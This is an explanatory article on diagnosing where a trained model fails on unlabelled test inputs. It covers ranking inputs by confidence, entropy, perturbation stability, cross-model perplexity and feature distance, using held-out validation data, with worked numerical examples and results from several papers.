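# Using held-out validation data to diagnose where a model fails on unlabelled test inputs

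## What can held-out data say about a test input that has no label?

Machine-learning teams often want to know where a trained model goes wrong on new inputs before anyone has labelled them. One way is to compute a number for each input that doesn't require its label and tends to be high when the model is right and low when it is wrong. The team tests the number on held-out data (labelled examples that the model never trained on), then ranks the new inputs by it and examines those at the top and bottom. This practice has no settled name. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, counted four research fields that pursue some version of it, each with its own evaluation method. Software testers have another version, called test case prioritisation.

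Labelled data comes in portions, according to what the team does with it. The model learns from the training set: an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels, so good results there are weak evidence of good results elsewhere. The validation set consists of labelled examples that played no part in the fitting. For each of them the team has both the model's output and the correct answer, and so it knows which ones are failures, meaning cases where the output is wrong by the task's own standard. For a classifier that is simply the wrong class. With a test input the team has only the output. It can run the model and record everything that goes on inside, but the correct answer is missing. (Benchmark papers also speak of a "test set", and there the researchers do hold the labels and keep them back for the final scoring.)

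Held-out data loses some of its reliability as a measure of error once it has been used to choose a model. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) split CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, into six parts: 45,000 images for training, 2,000 for choosing which saved version of the network to keep, three sets of 1,000 for building and calibrating scores, and 10,000 for the final test. The network's error rate was 6.05% on the 2,000 images used to choose the version, and between 6.9% and 8.1% on the four sets used for neither training nor that choice. Some of the gap may be chance, but a gap in this direction is expected when a researcher keeps the version that did best on the same 2,000 images.

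A validation set first gives an overall accuracy, which is an average, so very different patterns of failure can produce the same figure. In *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026), two systems that inflect Japanese verbs reach 97.98% and 97.73% accuracy overall, but their errors are concentrated in a few rare classes of verb. The paper measures this concentration with a disparity ratio, which is a group's share of the errors divided by its share of the data. Accuracy can also hide what kind of error a group suffers. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) points out that a face recognition system can be equally accurate on two groups of people but have quite different rates of false matches and missed matches for each group.

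An average error is just as poor a guide to the error on a single input. In *Diagnostic Tool for Out-of-Sample Model Evaluation*, Hult, Zachariah and Stoica (2022) fitted a model to Californian house prices and checked it on 150 held-out city blocks. The mean error was about $35,000, but the 90% confidence bound on the error for one new block was nearly $80,000.

### The procedure

The fit statistic is the number used to rank inputs. The team computes it for one input at a time, without the label, and a high value means a good fit. The simplest example is the probability that a classifier gives to its top class. Papers differ on the direction (Jaeger and colleagues give high scores to trustworthy outputs, Gogulapati to suspect ones), but flipping the sign makes them consistent.

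1. Compute the fit statistic for every validation input.
2. Bring in the validation labels and relate the statistic to the known failures, for instance by sorting the inputs, cutting the list into groups and counting the failures in each.
3. Compute exactly the same statistic for every test input.
4. Rank the test inputs from the lowest value to the highest.
5. Inspect both ends. The worst-fit end, with the lowest values, is where failures ought to be common. The best-fit end gives something to compare them with, and any failure that turns up there is one the statistic missed.

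People can rarely inspect every input, so *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) judges a ranking by how soon the failures appear when the inspection budget is much smaller than the number of inputs. Only Step 2 needs held-out labels. A team that skips it still gets a ranking, but has no evidence that the bottom contains more failures than the top.

### A running example

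In a hypothetical example, an image classifier gets 100 of its 1,000 validation images wrong. The team sorts the images by fit and divides the sorted list into five groups of 200.

| Validation group | Failures | Successes | Failure rate | Failure rate in this group and all better-fitting ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst fit | 60 | 140 | 30% | 10% |
| Second | 22 | 178 | 11% | 5% |
| Third | 10 | 190 | 5% | 3% |
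| Fourth | 5 | 195 | 2.5% | 2% |
| Best fit | 3 | 197 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The failures are concentrated among the inputs with the worst fit. The failure AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the statistic separates failures from successes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a lower fit than a randomly chosen success, with a tie counting as half. A statistic unrelated to failure gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

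There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one failure and one success. The table gives only the group of each image, so treat two images in the same group as tied. Each of the 60 failures in the worst-fit group then ranks below the 760 successes in the other four groups and ties with the 140 in its own, which makes 760 + 70 = 830. The same count for a failure in each of the remaining groups, going down the table, comes to 671, 487, 294.5 and 98.5. So

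$$\frac{60\cdot 830 + 22\cdot 671 + 10\cdot 487 + 5\cdot 294.5 + 3\cdot 98.5}{90{,}000} = \frac{71{,}200}{90{,}000} \approx 0.79.$$

Grouping the values loses some of their ordering. About 17.5% of the pairs fall inside a single group, so the exact figure could be anything from 0.70 to 0.88, depending on how the individual values order those pairs.

A team that plans to act on the ranking will care more about the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs the team keeps after setting aside the worst-fit ones, and risk is the failure rate among those it keeps. Without the worst-fit fifth, 800 images remain, with 22 + 10 + 5 + 3 = 40 failures among them. The risk at 80% coverage is 5%, half the risk at full coverage. The last column of the table gives the rest of the curve.

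Researchers disagree about which measure to prefer. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) favours AUROC because the risk-coverage curve depends on the model's starting accuracy. An ensemble of several models usually makes fewer errors to begin with, so its curve can be lower even if its scores are no better at picking out the errors. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve because they want accuracy to count. Some scoring methods change the classifier itself, and one that adds easily spotted errors can raise its AUROC. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) agree that AUROC leaves out too much, but they argue that the area under the risk-coverage curve puts too much weight on failures near the best-fit end of the ranking. Most of this dispute doesn't matter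 to a team with one finished model, because its 100 failures are the same whichever measure it uses.

Whichever measure is used, the classifier gets most of the worst-fit fifth right. That fifth contains 60% of the failures, three times its share of the data, but the classifier is still right on 140 of its 200 images, or 70%. This is partly because there are only 100 failures in all, so even if a perfect statistic placed every one of them in this group, failures would make up only half of it.

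For Gogulapati's real classifier, the ranking was much better, but most of the worst-fit images were still classified correctly. The ranking used entropy, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, and its failure AUROC was 0.92. The worst-fit 2,000 of the 10,000 test images contained 610 of the 708 errors, so the classifier was right on about 70% of those 2,000 images. With a perfect ranking, it would still have been right on 65%. Even among the worst-fit 1,000, only 427 were errors.

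### From the validation images to the test images

The team also has 2,000 unlabelled test images. To apply the table to them, it must assume that the validation and test cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable and, as Hult and colleagues note, so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. If the team collected 3,000 images and picked 1,000 of them at random for labelling, that random choice makes the two sets exchangeable. If the test images arrived a year later from a different camera, the validation and test cases may well come from different distributions, which is called a distribution shift, and the rates in the table may no longer hold.

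If exchangeability holds, the team can estimate how failures are spread over the test ranking without seeing any test labels. Each fifth of the ranking contains 400 images, so the team should expect about 120 failures (30%) in the worst-fit fifth and about 6 (1.5%) in the best-fit fifth. The three fifths in between should have about 44, 20 and 10, for a total of about 200 failures.

These expectations are based on a sample, which is very small for the best-fit images. Three failures in 200 images are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate of about 0.3% to 4.3%, so the expected number of failures in the best-fit 400 could be as low as one or as high as seventeen. The estimate of 120 is more reliable, with a corresponding range of roughly 95 to 150.

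Gogulapati's figures provide a test of such a projection on real images. With one entropy cut-off, 846 of 1,000 calibration images passed, and the classifier got 15 of those wrong. At the same error rate, the 8,482 test images that passed would include about 150 errors, and they actually included 174. For a looser cut-off, the projection was about 500 errors and the actual number was 418. The projections were roughly right, one too low and the other too high, but two cut-offs on one classifier are limited evidence.

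These failure rates describe groups of images. The classifier is either right or wrong on any one test image from the worst-fit 400, and the 30% is how often it fails on images from that part of the ranking. Another fit statistic might place the same image in a group where 5% fail, and both percentages would be correct for their own groups.

Statisticians who work on prediction ranges also distinguish between guarantees for a group and guarantees for individual cases. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) gives the example of 100 new patients. An ordinary 90% guarantee means that the true response lies in the predicted range for about 90 of them, but the 90% may not hold for patients with given characteristics. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, note that exact guarantees for given characteristics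 are impossible without assumptions about the underlying distribution. More validation images would make the 30% more precise, but it would still be a rate for a group.

### Whole batches, and failures with labels

Ranking single inputs is different from judging a whole unlabelled batch, though the two are easy to confuse. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026), for example, presents a method for estimating one performance figure for an entire dataset. In the running example, that figure would be an accuracy of about 90%, which would not identify the 200 failures.

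Other batch methods only raise an alarm. One is D3M, introduced in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025). The last layer of its classifier gives a probability distribution over outputs instead of fixed values, so D3M can draw many slightly different sets of predictions for the same batch. It measures how often each set disagrees with the classifier's main predictions and keeps the highest disagreement rate. Repeating this on random batches of held-out inputs gives a range of normal rates, and D3M raises an alarm if a new batch's rate falls in, say, the top 10% of that range. This comparison doesn't use the held-out labels, which the ranking procedure needs to connect fit with failure.

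How often D3M correctly detects deterioration depends on the data and the batch size. On tissue images from new hospitals, it detected the deterioration in 89% of batches of 10 and 99% of batches of 50. On CIFAR-10.1, a later re-collection of CIFAR-10's test images, the figures were 40% and 74%. On heart disease records they were 38% and 69%, and varied a great deal between runs.

D3M should also avoid raising alarms when the inputs change but the model still performs well. Nguyen and colleagues report that it did so on several years of hospital records, during which the model's performance barely dropped, while methods that only measure the distance between old and new data raised many alarms. A shift in the inputs can even improve accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a classifier for tabular data whose accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points when the inputs changed from men's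 census records to women's.

An alarm over a batch of 50 images does not show which of them are the problem. A ranking does single out images, but their order alone cannot show that the batch as a whole has become harder, because there is always a worst-fit fifth, even among 2,000 images that the model classifies perfectly.

Error analysis on labelled data is different again, because the analyst starts from known failures. *VibE* (2025) is a tool for analysing the errors of computer-vision models. Its users compare the model's performance across subgroups of images and match the poor performers with possible causes listed by GPT-4. Gogulapati could report that 133 of the 708 test errors were confusions between cats and dogs because the test images were labelled. The team in the running example can study its 100 validation failures in the same way, and probably should do so first. But the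 test images should contain about twice as many failures, perhaps including kinds too rare to have appeared among those 100, and the team has only the fit statistic to help find them.

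## Which number from the model itself should inputs be ranked by?

The cheapest fit statistics come from numbers that a classifier produces anyway. The last layer of a neural network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities don't have to match how often the classifier is right, because a ranking uses only their order.

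### Statistics from a single output

Let $p_{(1)}$ be the largest probability in the output and $p_{(2)}$ the second largest. Four statistics are in common use.

| Statistic | Formula | Value when all $N$ classes have equal probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | $p_{(1)}$ | $1/N$ |
| Margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | $0$ |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | $\ln N$ |
| Gini score | $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$ | $1 - 1/N$ |

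Entropy and the Gini score are high when the fit is poor, so the team ranks by their negatives.

*DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) proposes using the Gini score to decide which unlabelled images people should label first. The score is the chance that two classes drawn independently from the classifier's output probabilities differ. It is 0.5 for an output of (0.5, 0.5) and 0.18 for (0.9, 0.1). It is highest when all classes have the same probability, because moving a little probability from a more likely class to a less likely one raises the score. The paper describes entropy as almost equivalent but considers the Gini score simpler because it needs no logarithms.

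The choice often makes no difference. In their worked example, the output (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has the worst fit, followed by (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and the other three statistics give the same order. With only two classes, all four statistics always give the same order, because one probability determines the whole output.

With three or more classes, they can disagree. Suppose the classifier in the running example has three classes, and two of the 2,000 test images get the outputs below.

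| | Image A: (0.62, 0.30, 0.08) | Image B: (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) | Worse fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.62 | 0.62 | Tie |
| Margin | 0.32 | 0.43 | A |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.86 | 0.93 | B |
| Gini score | 0.519 | 0.543 | B |

Image A has the smaller margin because its second most likely class is closer in probability to its first. Image B has the higher entropy and Gini score because the remaining 0.38 is split evenly between two classes. A team with time to inspect only one of them will look at A if it ranks by margin and at B if it ranks by entropy or the Gini score.

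We can't tell from the outputs alone which ranking is better. If the probabilities were exactly right, both images would have a 38% chance of failure, so the tie on highest probability would be correct. The Gini score would then be the failure rate of a classifier that picked its class at random in proportion to the probabilities, but real classifiers output the most probable class. The other statistics can therefore improve on the highest probability only where the probabilities are systematically wrong, and the kind of error may differ between classifiers.

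On average, the highest probability, the margin and entropy perform about equally well. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports a failure AUROC of 0.876 for the highest probability, 0.874 for the margin (computed from logits) and 0.870 for entropy in 48 runs of image classifiers. The largest logit, without the softmax, reached only 0.804. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) likewise found that the highest probability and entropy do as well as the Gini score. Two rankings with the same average performance can still give inspectors different images to check.

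Software testers have also tried to rank inputs by activity inside the network. Neuron coverage, which they adapted from code coverage, counts how many of the network's units respond strongly to an input. It often fails to distinguish inputs. One variant counts the $k$ most active units in each layer, so it gives every individual input the same value. Feng and colleagues ranked 10,000 images of handwritten digits and measured how early the failures appeared, on a scale where the best possible order scores 1 and the worst 0. Ranking by the Gini score reached 0.984, and no coverage method exceeded 0.66.

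*Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the four output statistics only apply to classifiers with a softmax layer, which rules out models that predict a quantity such as a price. The statistics also give the worst scores to inputs near the decision boundary, where a small change in the probabilities would change the top class. Li, Li and colleagues object in *TestRank* that a good classifier gets many of these inputs right, and that some failures lie far from the boundary.

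### Disagreement between models, and between stages of training

A single output doesn't show how much it depends on chance in training. To find out, a team can train several models on the same data from different random starting points and compare their outputs for each input. Using dropout takes less computation because it needs only one trained model. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. If the team leaves it on at test time, each pass through the network gives a slightly different output. Li and colleagues note that this only works if the network has a dropout layer or is a Bayesian network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers.

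The simplest measure of agreement is the share of passes that give the most common class. Mutual information is a finer measure that separates disagreement between outputs from uncertainty within each output, either of which can spread out the average. Suppose two models give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for one image, while both give (0.5, 0.5) for another. The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Mutual information is this entropy minus the average entropy of the separate outputs, which is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 for the first image and 0 for the second. High mutual information means poor fit, so the ranking again uses the negative.

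Extra models may add little if they are too alike. Kalita and Singh tested ensembles of five final layers on top of one shared network. Averaging the five outputs raised the failure AUROC of the highest probability from 0.851 to 0.854. Networks trained separately from start to finish would differ more and might do better.

Variance of gradients, or VoG, compares a network with earlier versions of itself. Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, use checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. For checkpoint $t$ and pixel $i$, the gradient $S_{t,i}$ measures how much the logit of the predicted class would change if the pixel changed slightly. With $K$ checkpoints, $M$ pixels and $\mu_i$ as the average gradient at pixel $i$,

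$$\mathrm{VoG} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\left(S_{t,i}-\mu_i\right)^2}$$

Despite its name, VoG is a standard deviation, because of the square root. Some classes have higher values overall than others, so the last step subtracts the average VoG of the image's class and divides by the standard deviation within that class. The reasoning is that the gradients for easy images stop changing much once the network classifies them well, while those for hard images keep changing late in training, so a high VoG indicates a poor fit.

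Agarwal and colleagues show both ends of this ranking for test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network misclassified 15 of the 25 images with the highest VoG and 3 of the 25 with the lowest, compared with 23% of all test images. Two of the three errors at the low end are minor, since the network labelled a bathtub "tub" and a cassette "cassette player".

The direction of the ranking depends on which checkpoints are used. Images with high VoG had the highest error rates when it was computed from the last three epochs (passes through the training data), but lower error rates than the rest when it was computed from the first three. A team that used the wrong checkpoints would rank its inputs in reverse order, and might not notice without labelled data. Three checkpoints are enough for a stable ranking, according to Agarwal and colleagues, but a team with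 only the finished model cannot compute VoG.

### Stability under small changes to the input

A team that has only the finished model can alter the input instead. If turning a photograph by two degrees changes the model's answer from "cat" to "dog", the original answer looks unreliable. Kalita and Singh tested this with six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint random noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. To check that these don't change the correct answer, they had a vision-language model classify 360 altered images, and it gave the original class every time.

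They compute three scores for each image. Let $\hat y$ be the predicted class for the original image and $c$ its highest probability, with $\hat y^{(k)}$ and $c^{(k)}$ the same quantities after change $k$. Label stability $S$ is the share of the $K = 6$ changes that leave the predicted class the same. Confidence deviation $D$ is the average movement of the highest probability. The consistency score $C$ combines them:

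$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat y^{(k)}=\hat y\right],\qquad D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|c-c^{(k)}\right|,\qquad C = \tfrac12 S + \tfrac12(1-D)$$

If an image keeps its class under five of the six changes and its highest probability moves by 0.06 on average, then $S \approx 0.83$, $D = 0.06$ and $C \approx 0.89$. A flip from "cat" at 0.7 to "dog" at 0.7 adds nothing to the deviation $D$, because the highest probability is still 0.7. Kalita and Singh tried three other definitions of $D$, and the best of them raised the failure AUROC of $C$ from 0.819 to 0.833 over 48 runs. Ranking by the highest probability gave 0.876 on the same runs.

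#### Why a flip implies a small margin

The reason for this shortfall lies in a short proof. Let $\gamma$ be the logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes that an alteration makes to the logits. Suppose the predicted class flips from $a$ to $b$. Before the alteration, the logit of $a$ was higher than that of $b$ by at least $\gamma$. Afterwards, the logit of $b$ is at least as high as that of $a$. The gap must therefore have closed by at least $\gamma$, which can only happen if the logit of $b$ rises relative to that of $a$:

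$$\gamma \;\le\; \Delta_b-\Delta_a \;\le\; |\Delta_a|+|\Delta_b| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

Here the displacement $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The last step holds because two numbers with a fixed sum of squares have the largest sum when they are equal.

The logit margin equals $\ln(p_{(1)}/p_{(2)})$, so in the earlier example it is 0.73 for image A and 1.18 for image B. Dividing by $\sqrt2$ shows that no alteration with a displacement below 0.51 can flip A, and none below 0.84 can flip B. If the alterations moved the logits of both images by similar amounts, A would flip more often, and stability would add little information beyond the margin.

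Whether a flip happens therefore depends on the original logits, which the team already has, and on how the alteration changes them. Stability can add information only if the alteration tends to change the logits of failures differently from those of successes with the same original logits. Kalita and Singh prove that otherwise no score using both stability and the logits can have a higher failure AUROC than the best possible score from the logits alone. The highest probability may not be that best possible score, so the proof does not rule out a practical advantage for stability, and experiments are needed to test whether there is one.

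They tested the condition by sorting images into tenths by margin and comparing failures with successes inside each tenth. Displacement separated the two with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance, and the AUROC was above 0.5 in only 37 of 84 runs. So on ordinary images, the alterations move failures and successes by about the same amount, and the images that flip mostly have small margins.

#### The 201 evaluations

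The full comparison covers 201 evaluations on unaltered test images, with three random seeds for each set-up. A "frozen" network keeps its ImageNet weights, and only a new final layer is trained on the task. The figures are average failure AUROCs.

| Models | Evaluations | Highest probability | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
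| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks with full CIFAR-10 training | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen mixed architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five final layers | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The consistency score did worse than the highest probability for every kind of model. For the frozen convolutional networks, the gap was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). Label stability on its own did even worse, partly because it has only seven possible values and so leaves many images tied.

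The consistency score also takes more compute than the highest probability. It needs seven passes through the network instead of one, and its measured running time was 8 to 15 times as long. It did not help as a supplement either. When Kalita and Singh added label stability and confidence deviation to a statistical model that already used the highest probability and the margin, the AUROC fell by 0.001.

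Altered copies were more useful for averaging. Kalita and Singh also mirrored each image, shifted it by two pixels and averaged the confidence over the copies. Averaging scored 0.939 on the networks with full CIFAR-10 training, compared with 0.920 for the highest probability on the original image, but it made no difference on the thirteen mixed architectures.

The inequality can be used to set a threshold on the margin without labels. Kalita and Singh computed $\sqrt2$ times the largest displacement under the six changes for each of 1,000 held-out images, and chose a threshold that about 95% of these values fall below. A test image with a margin above the threshold can flip only if its logits move unusually far. If the held-out and test images are exchangeable, the chance that an image both passes the threshold and flips is at most 5%. The classifiers were right on 98.9% of the images that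 passed and 82.6% of the rest. However, only 23% of images passed, and only 1.2% did for the frozen convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

#### Noise, attacks and stable mistakes

Stability did help when the images were noisy. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of artificial damage. Across all 19, the consistency score was slightly worse than the highest probability (0.828 against 0.835), but on the four kinds of noise it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Noise inflates the classifier's probabilities, and the average highest probability was 0.38 above the accuracy. A light blur removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes under blur probably depended on the noise. A score based only on the blur reached 0.878 on noisy images, against 0.753 for the margin.

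A team would have to know that noise was the problem before using the consistency score, because on blurred images it was about 0.04 worse than the margin. Kalita and Singh tried to avoid this by training a small model to combine the consistency scores with the usual confidence scores. Under noise, the small model gained 0.13 when it was trained on labelled images with the same noise, but only 0.009 when trained on clean images and 0.002 when trained on all the other families of damage.

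Stability also helped identify images that an attacker had altered to make the classifier assign a high probability to a wrong class. For the weakest attack, the consistency score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the highest probability. An attacker who knew about the score could lower its AUROC to 0.09 with a stronger attack, but only 6% of those attacks still changed the prediction.

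A stable answer can be wrong. On retinal scans, the frozen networks were right only 57% to 66% of the time, yet their average consistency scores were between 0.93 and 0.95. This was partly because some diseases were rare in the training data but common in the test data. One network recognised only 12% of the scans with drusen (deposits under the retina), and its wrong answers for these scans were as stable as any others.

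### When the output is text

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, so the team has a whole sequence of outputs to reduce to one number. It can average the entropy over the $T$ tokens of the answer, or it can compute the perplexity from the probabilities of the tokens $y_t$ that the model actually wrote in response to the prompt $x$:

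$$\mathrm{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p\left(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}\right)\right)$$

A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each token had a probability of 0.25. High entropy and high perplexity both mean poor fit.

The team can also ask the model for its confidence directly, either by having it state a score or by asking it whether a proposed answer is correct and using the probability of "Yes" as the fit statistic. A third approach, semantic entropy, is to sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing and compute the entropy over the groups.

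*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses two models. The generator writes an answer. The verifier then takes the question and the answer as input and, without writing anything itself, gives a probability for each token in the answer. Cross-model perplexity is the formula above with the verifier's probabilities in place of the generator's, so it is higher when the verifier gives the answer's tokens lower probabilities. Cross-model entropy is the average entropy of the verifier's probabilities at the same positions. In one example, a Llama model wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. A Qwen model gives that token a low probability, so the cross-model perplexity is high and the answer ranks as a poor fit.

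They tested seven models with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters, in 14 or 15 pairs per benchmark. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, TriviaQA of general-knowledge questions with or without a passage to consult, and GSM8K of mathematical word problems. These are the average failure AUROCs over all pairs:

| Statistic | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
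|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's entropy | 0.595 | 0.732 | 0.779 | 0.584 |
| Generator's perplexity | 0.607 | 0.658 | 0.687 | 0.533 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.727 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.625 | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.621 |

The clear gain is on MMLU, where cross-model perplexity gave the best result for 12 of the 15 pairs. For one of these pairs, the generator's accuracy differed by 74 percentage points between the best-fit and worst-fit fifths of its answers, compared with 23 points when using the generator's own entropy. On TriviaQA without a passage, however, the generator's entropy beat both cross-model statistics and required no second model. On GSM8K, none of the four statistics predicts failure well.

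Asking the verifier for its confidence worked badly. In Gorbett and Jana's tests, the probability of "Yes" had an average AUROC between 0.51 and 0.53 on MMLU and both versions of TriviaQA. They report two sets of results on GSM8K. For the same eight pairs of models, the average AUROC works out at 0.625 in one set and 0.463 in the other, so this statistic may be sensitive to details of the set-up.

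Methods that used more computation ranked inputs better on GSM8K. Cross-model perplexity scored 0.623, and semantic entropy with ten sampled answers scored 0.728. Having the verifier write its own answer and checking whether it matched the model's scored 0.898. This last method benefits from verifiers that are much better at the task than the model. The best verifier solved 90% of the problems, so its answers could nearly replace the missing labels.

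The verifier was at least as accurate as the generator in every pair, so it is unclear how well a weaker verifier would do. On TriviaQA with a passage, cross-model perplexity worked better when the verifier had a larger lead in accuracy. On MMLU the size of the lead made no clear difference, and the best result, 0.896, came from two models of similar size from different developers. Cross-model perplexity is of little use when both models make the same mistakes. Gorbett and Jana give the example of Mistral and Qwen models with accuracies of 64% and 65% on TriviaQA with a passage. Cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42 for this pair, worse than chance, while the generator's own entropy reached 0.847. A correct answer can also get a high perplexity if the verifier gives more probability to another way of phrasing it.

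## What do the held-out inputs and their labels add?

When a model is confidently wrong and its answer is stable, the statistics computed from its output all indicate a good fit. Held-out data can expose some of these mistakes because it shows how the model did on similar inputs. Even without labels, a team can check whether a test image resembles any held-out image. If the team knows which validation images the model failed on, it can train a second model to predict failure. It can also compare the validation outcomes with the classifier's probabilities to find which kinds of input get wrong probabilities.

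### Distance from known inputs

Raw pixels work poorly for measuring distance, since moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes most of their values. Teams usually compare features instead, the numbers that a late layer of a network computes for an input. The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance between the test image's features, $h(x)$, and those of the closest image in a reference set. Using the tenth closest image instead, for example, makes the result less dependent on a single odd image.

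The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the image is from the average of each class, and allows for the fact that features vary more in some directions than in others. With $\mu_c$ as the average features of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the features within classes, the squared distance to the nearest class is

$$M(x) = \min_c\,\left(h(x)-\mu_c\right)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\left(h(x)-\mu_c\right)$$

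Suppose two independent features have variances of 9 and 1. An image 3 units from the class average along the first feature has $M = 9/9 = 1$. An image 3 units away along the second has $M = 9/1 = 9$, because a gap of that size is much more unusual for that feature.

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, start from probability instead of distance. They call an input atypical if it has a low probability density under every class. To estimate the densities, they fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, with one covariance matrix for all classes. The negative logarithm of a Gaussian density is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so

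$$a(x) = -\max_c \ln \hat P(x \mid c) = \tfrac12 M(x) + \text{constant},$$

and atypicality ranks inputs in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. For a language model, they use the negative log-probability that the model gives to the prompt.

Li and colleagues describe a related pair of statistics from software testing, called surprise adequacy. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training inputs lie around the test input. The distance-based version is $d_a/d_b$, where $d_a$ is the distance from the test input to the nearest training input with the same predicted class, and $d_b$ is the distance from that training input to the nearest one with a different predicted class. If $d_b = 4$, the ratio is 0.5 when $d_a = 2$ and 1.5 when $d_a = 6$. In the second case, the test input is further from the nearest training input in its own predicted class than that training input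 is from the nearest one in another class. All these statistics are high when the fit is poor.

A model can classify an unusual input correctly and still have difficulty with a familiar one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the example of a picture that could be labelled either "hog" or "comic book". It resembles many training images, but the classifier's low confidence is justified. They also describe a toy hog, which the classifier labels with high confidence although the training data contains nothing like it.

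Distance is most useful when combined with confidence. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that, among predictions with similar confidence, those for atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident. They also proved, for the simple case of logistic regression on Gaussian data with weak effects and a large sample, that average overconfidence rises across equal groups of increasingly atypical inputs.

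A ranking by highest probability therefore places atypical inputs too high. Yuksekgonul and colleagues correct the probabilities with a labelled calibration set:

$$\ln \hat P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) = \left(c_2 a(x)^2 + c_1 a(x) + c_0\right)\ln \hat P(y\mid x) + S_y + \text{constant}$$

The factor in brackets depends on atypicality, and $S_y$ is a separate correction for each class. Suppose a typical image and an atypical one both have probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), with no class correction, and the factor is 1 for the typical image and 0.5 for the atypical one. The typical image keeps its highest probability of 0.9. For the atypical image, the ratio between the two probabilities falls from 9 to its square root, 3, so the highest probability becomes 0.75 and the image now has the worse fit of the two. With three classes, the method fits only six numbers, so a modest validation set may be enough.

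### Training data or validation data?

As published, atypicality and surprise adequacy both compare new inputs with the training data. This is reasonable, because the question is whether the model has learned from anything similar, and training sets are large. But the training images should not also be used to set which distances count as normal. Training pushes their features towards a pattern that produces the right labels, so they often lie closer to their class averages than new images of the same class do. If 95% of the training images are within a certain distance, considerably more than 5% of ordinary new images may be beyond it.

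Validation images don't have this problem. The team can measure how far the validation and test images are from the training set. The network wasn't trained on either group, so if the two are exchangeable, their distances are directly comparable.

The validation set can also serve as the reference. The team then has to leave each validation image out of the reference when computing that image's distance, since its nearest neighbour would otherwise be itself, at a distance of zero.

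Held-out data matters even more when the team wants to learn from failures. A large network may classify almost all of its training images correctly and still fail on 10% of new ones. Its training set then contains very few failures, and those may be unusual, such as images with wrong labels.

### Predicting failure from known failures

The simplest way to use the validation failures is to count how many of the validation images nearest to each test image the model got wrong. But with few neighbours the count is noisy. In the running example, 10% of validation images are failures. If these were scattered at random, about 7% of test images would have three or more failures among their ten nearest validation images, so about 140 of the 2,000 test images would look suspicious by chance.

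*TestRank*, by Li and colleagues, uses a trained network to combine information from neighbours, and also uses the classifier's own output.

1. Run the classifier on all images, labelled and unlabelled, and keep the logits.
2. Train a separate network to produce features, using all the images but no labels. Li and colleagues use a method called BYOL, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image.
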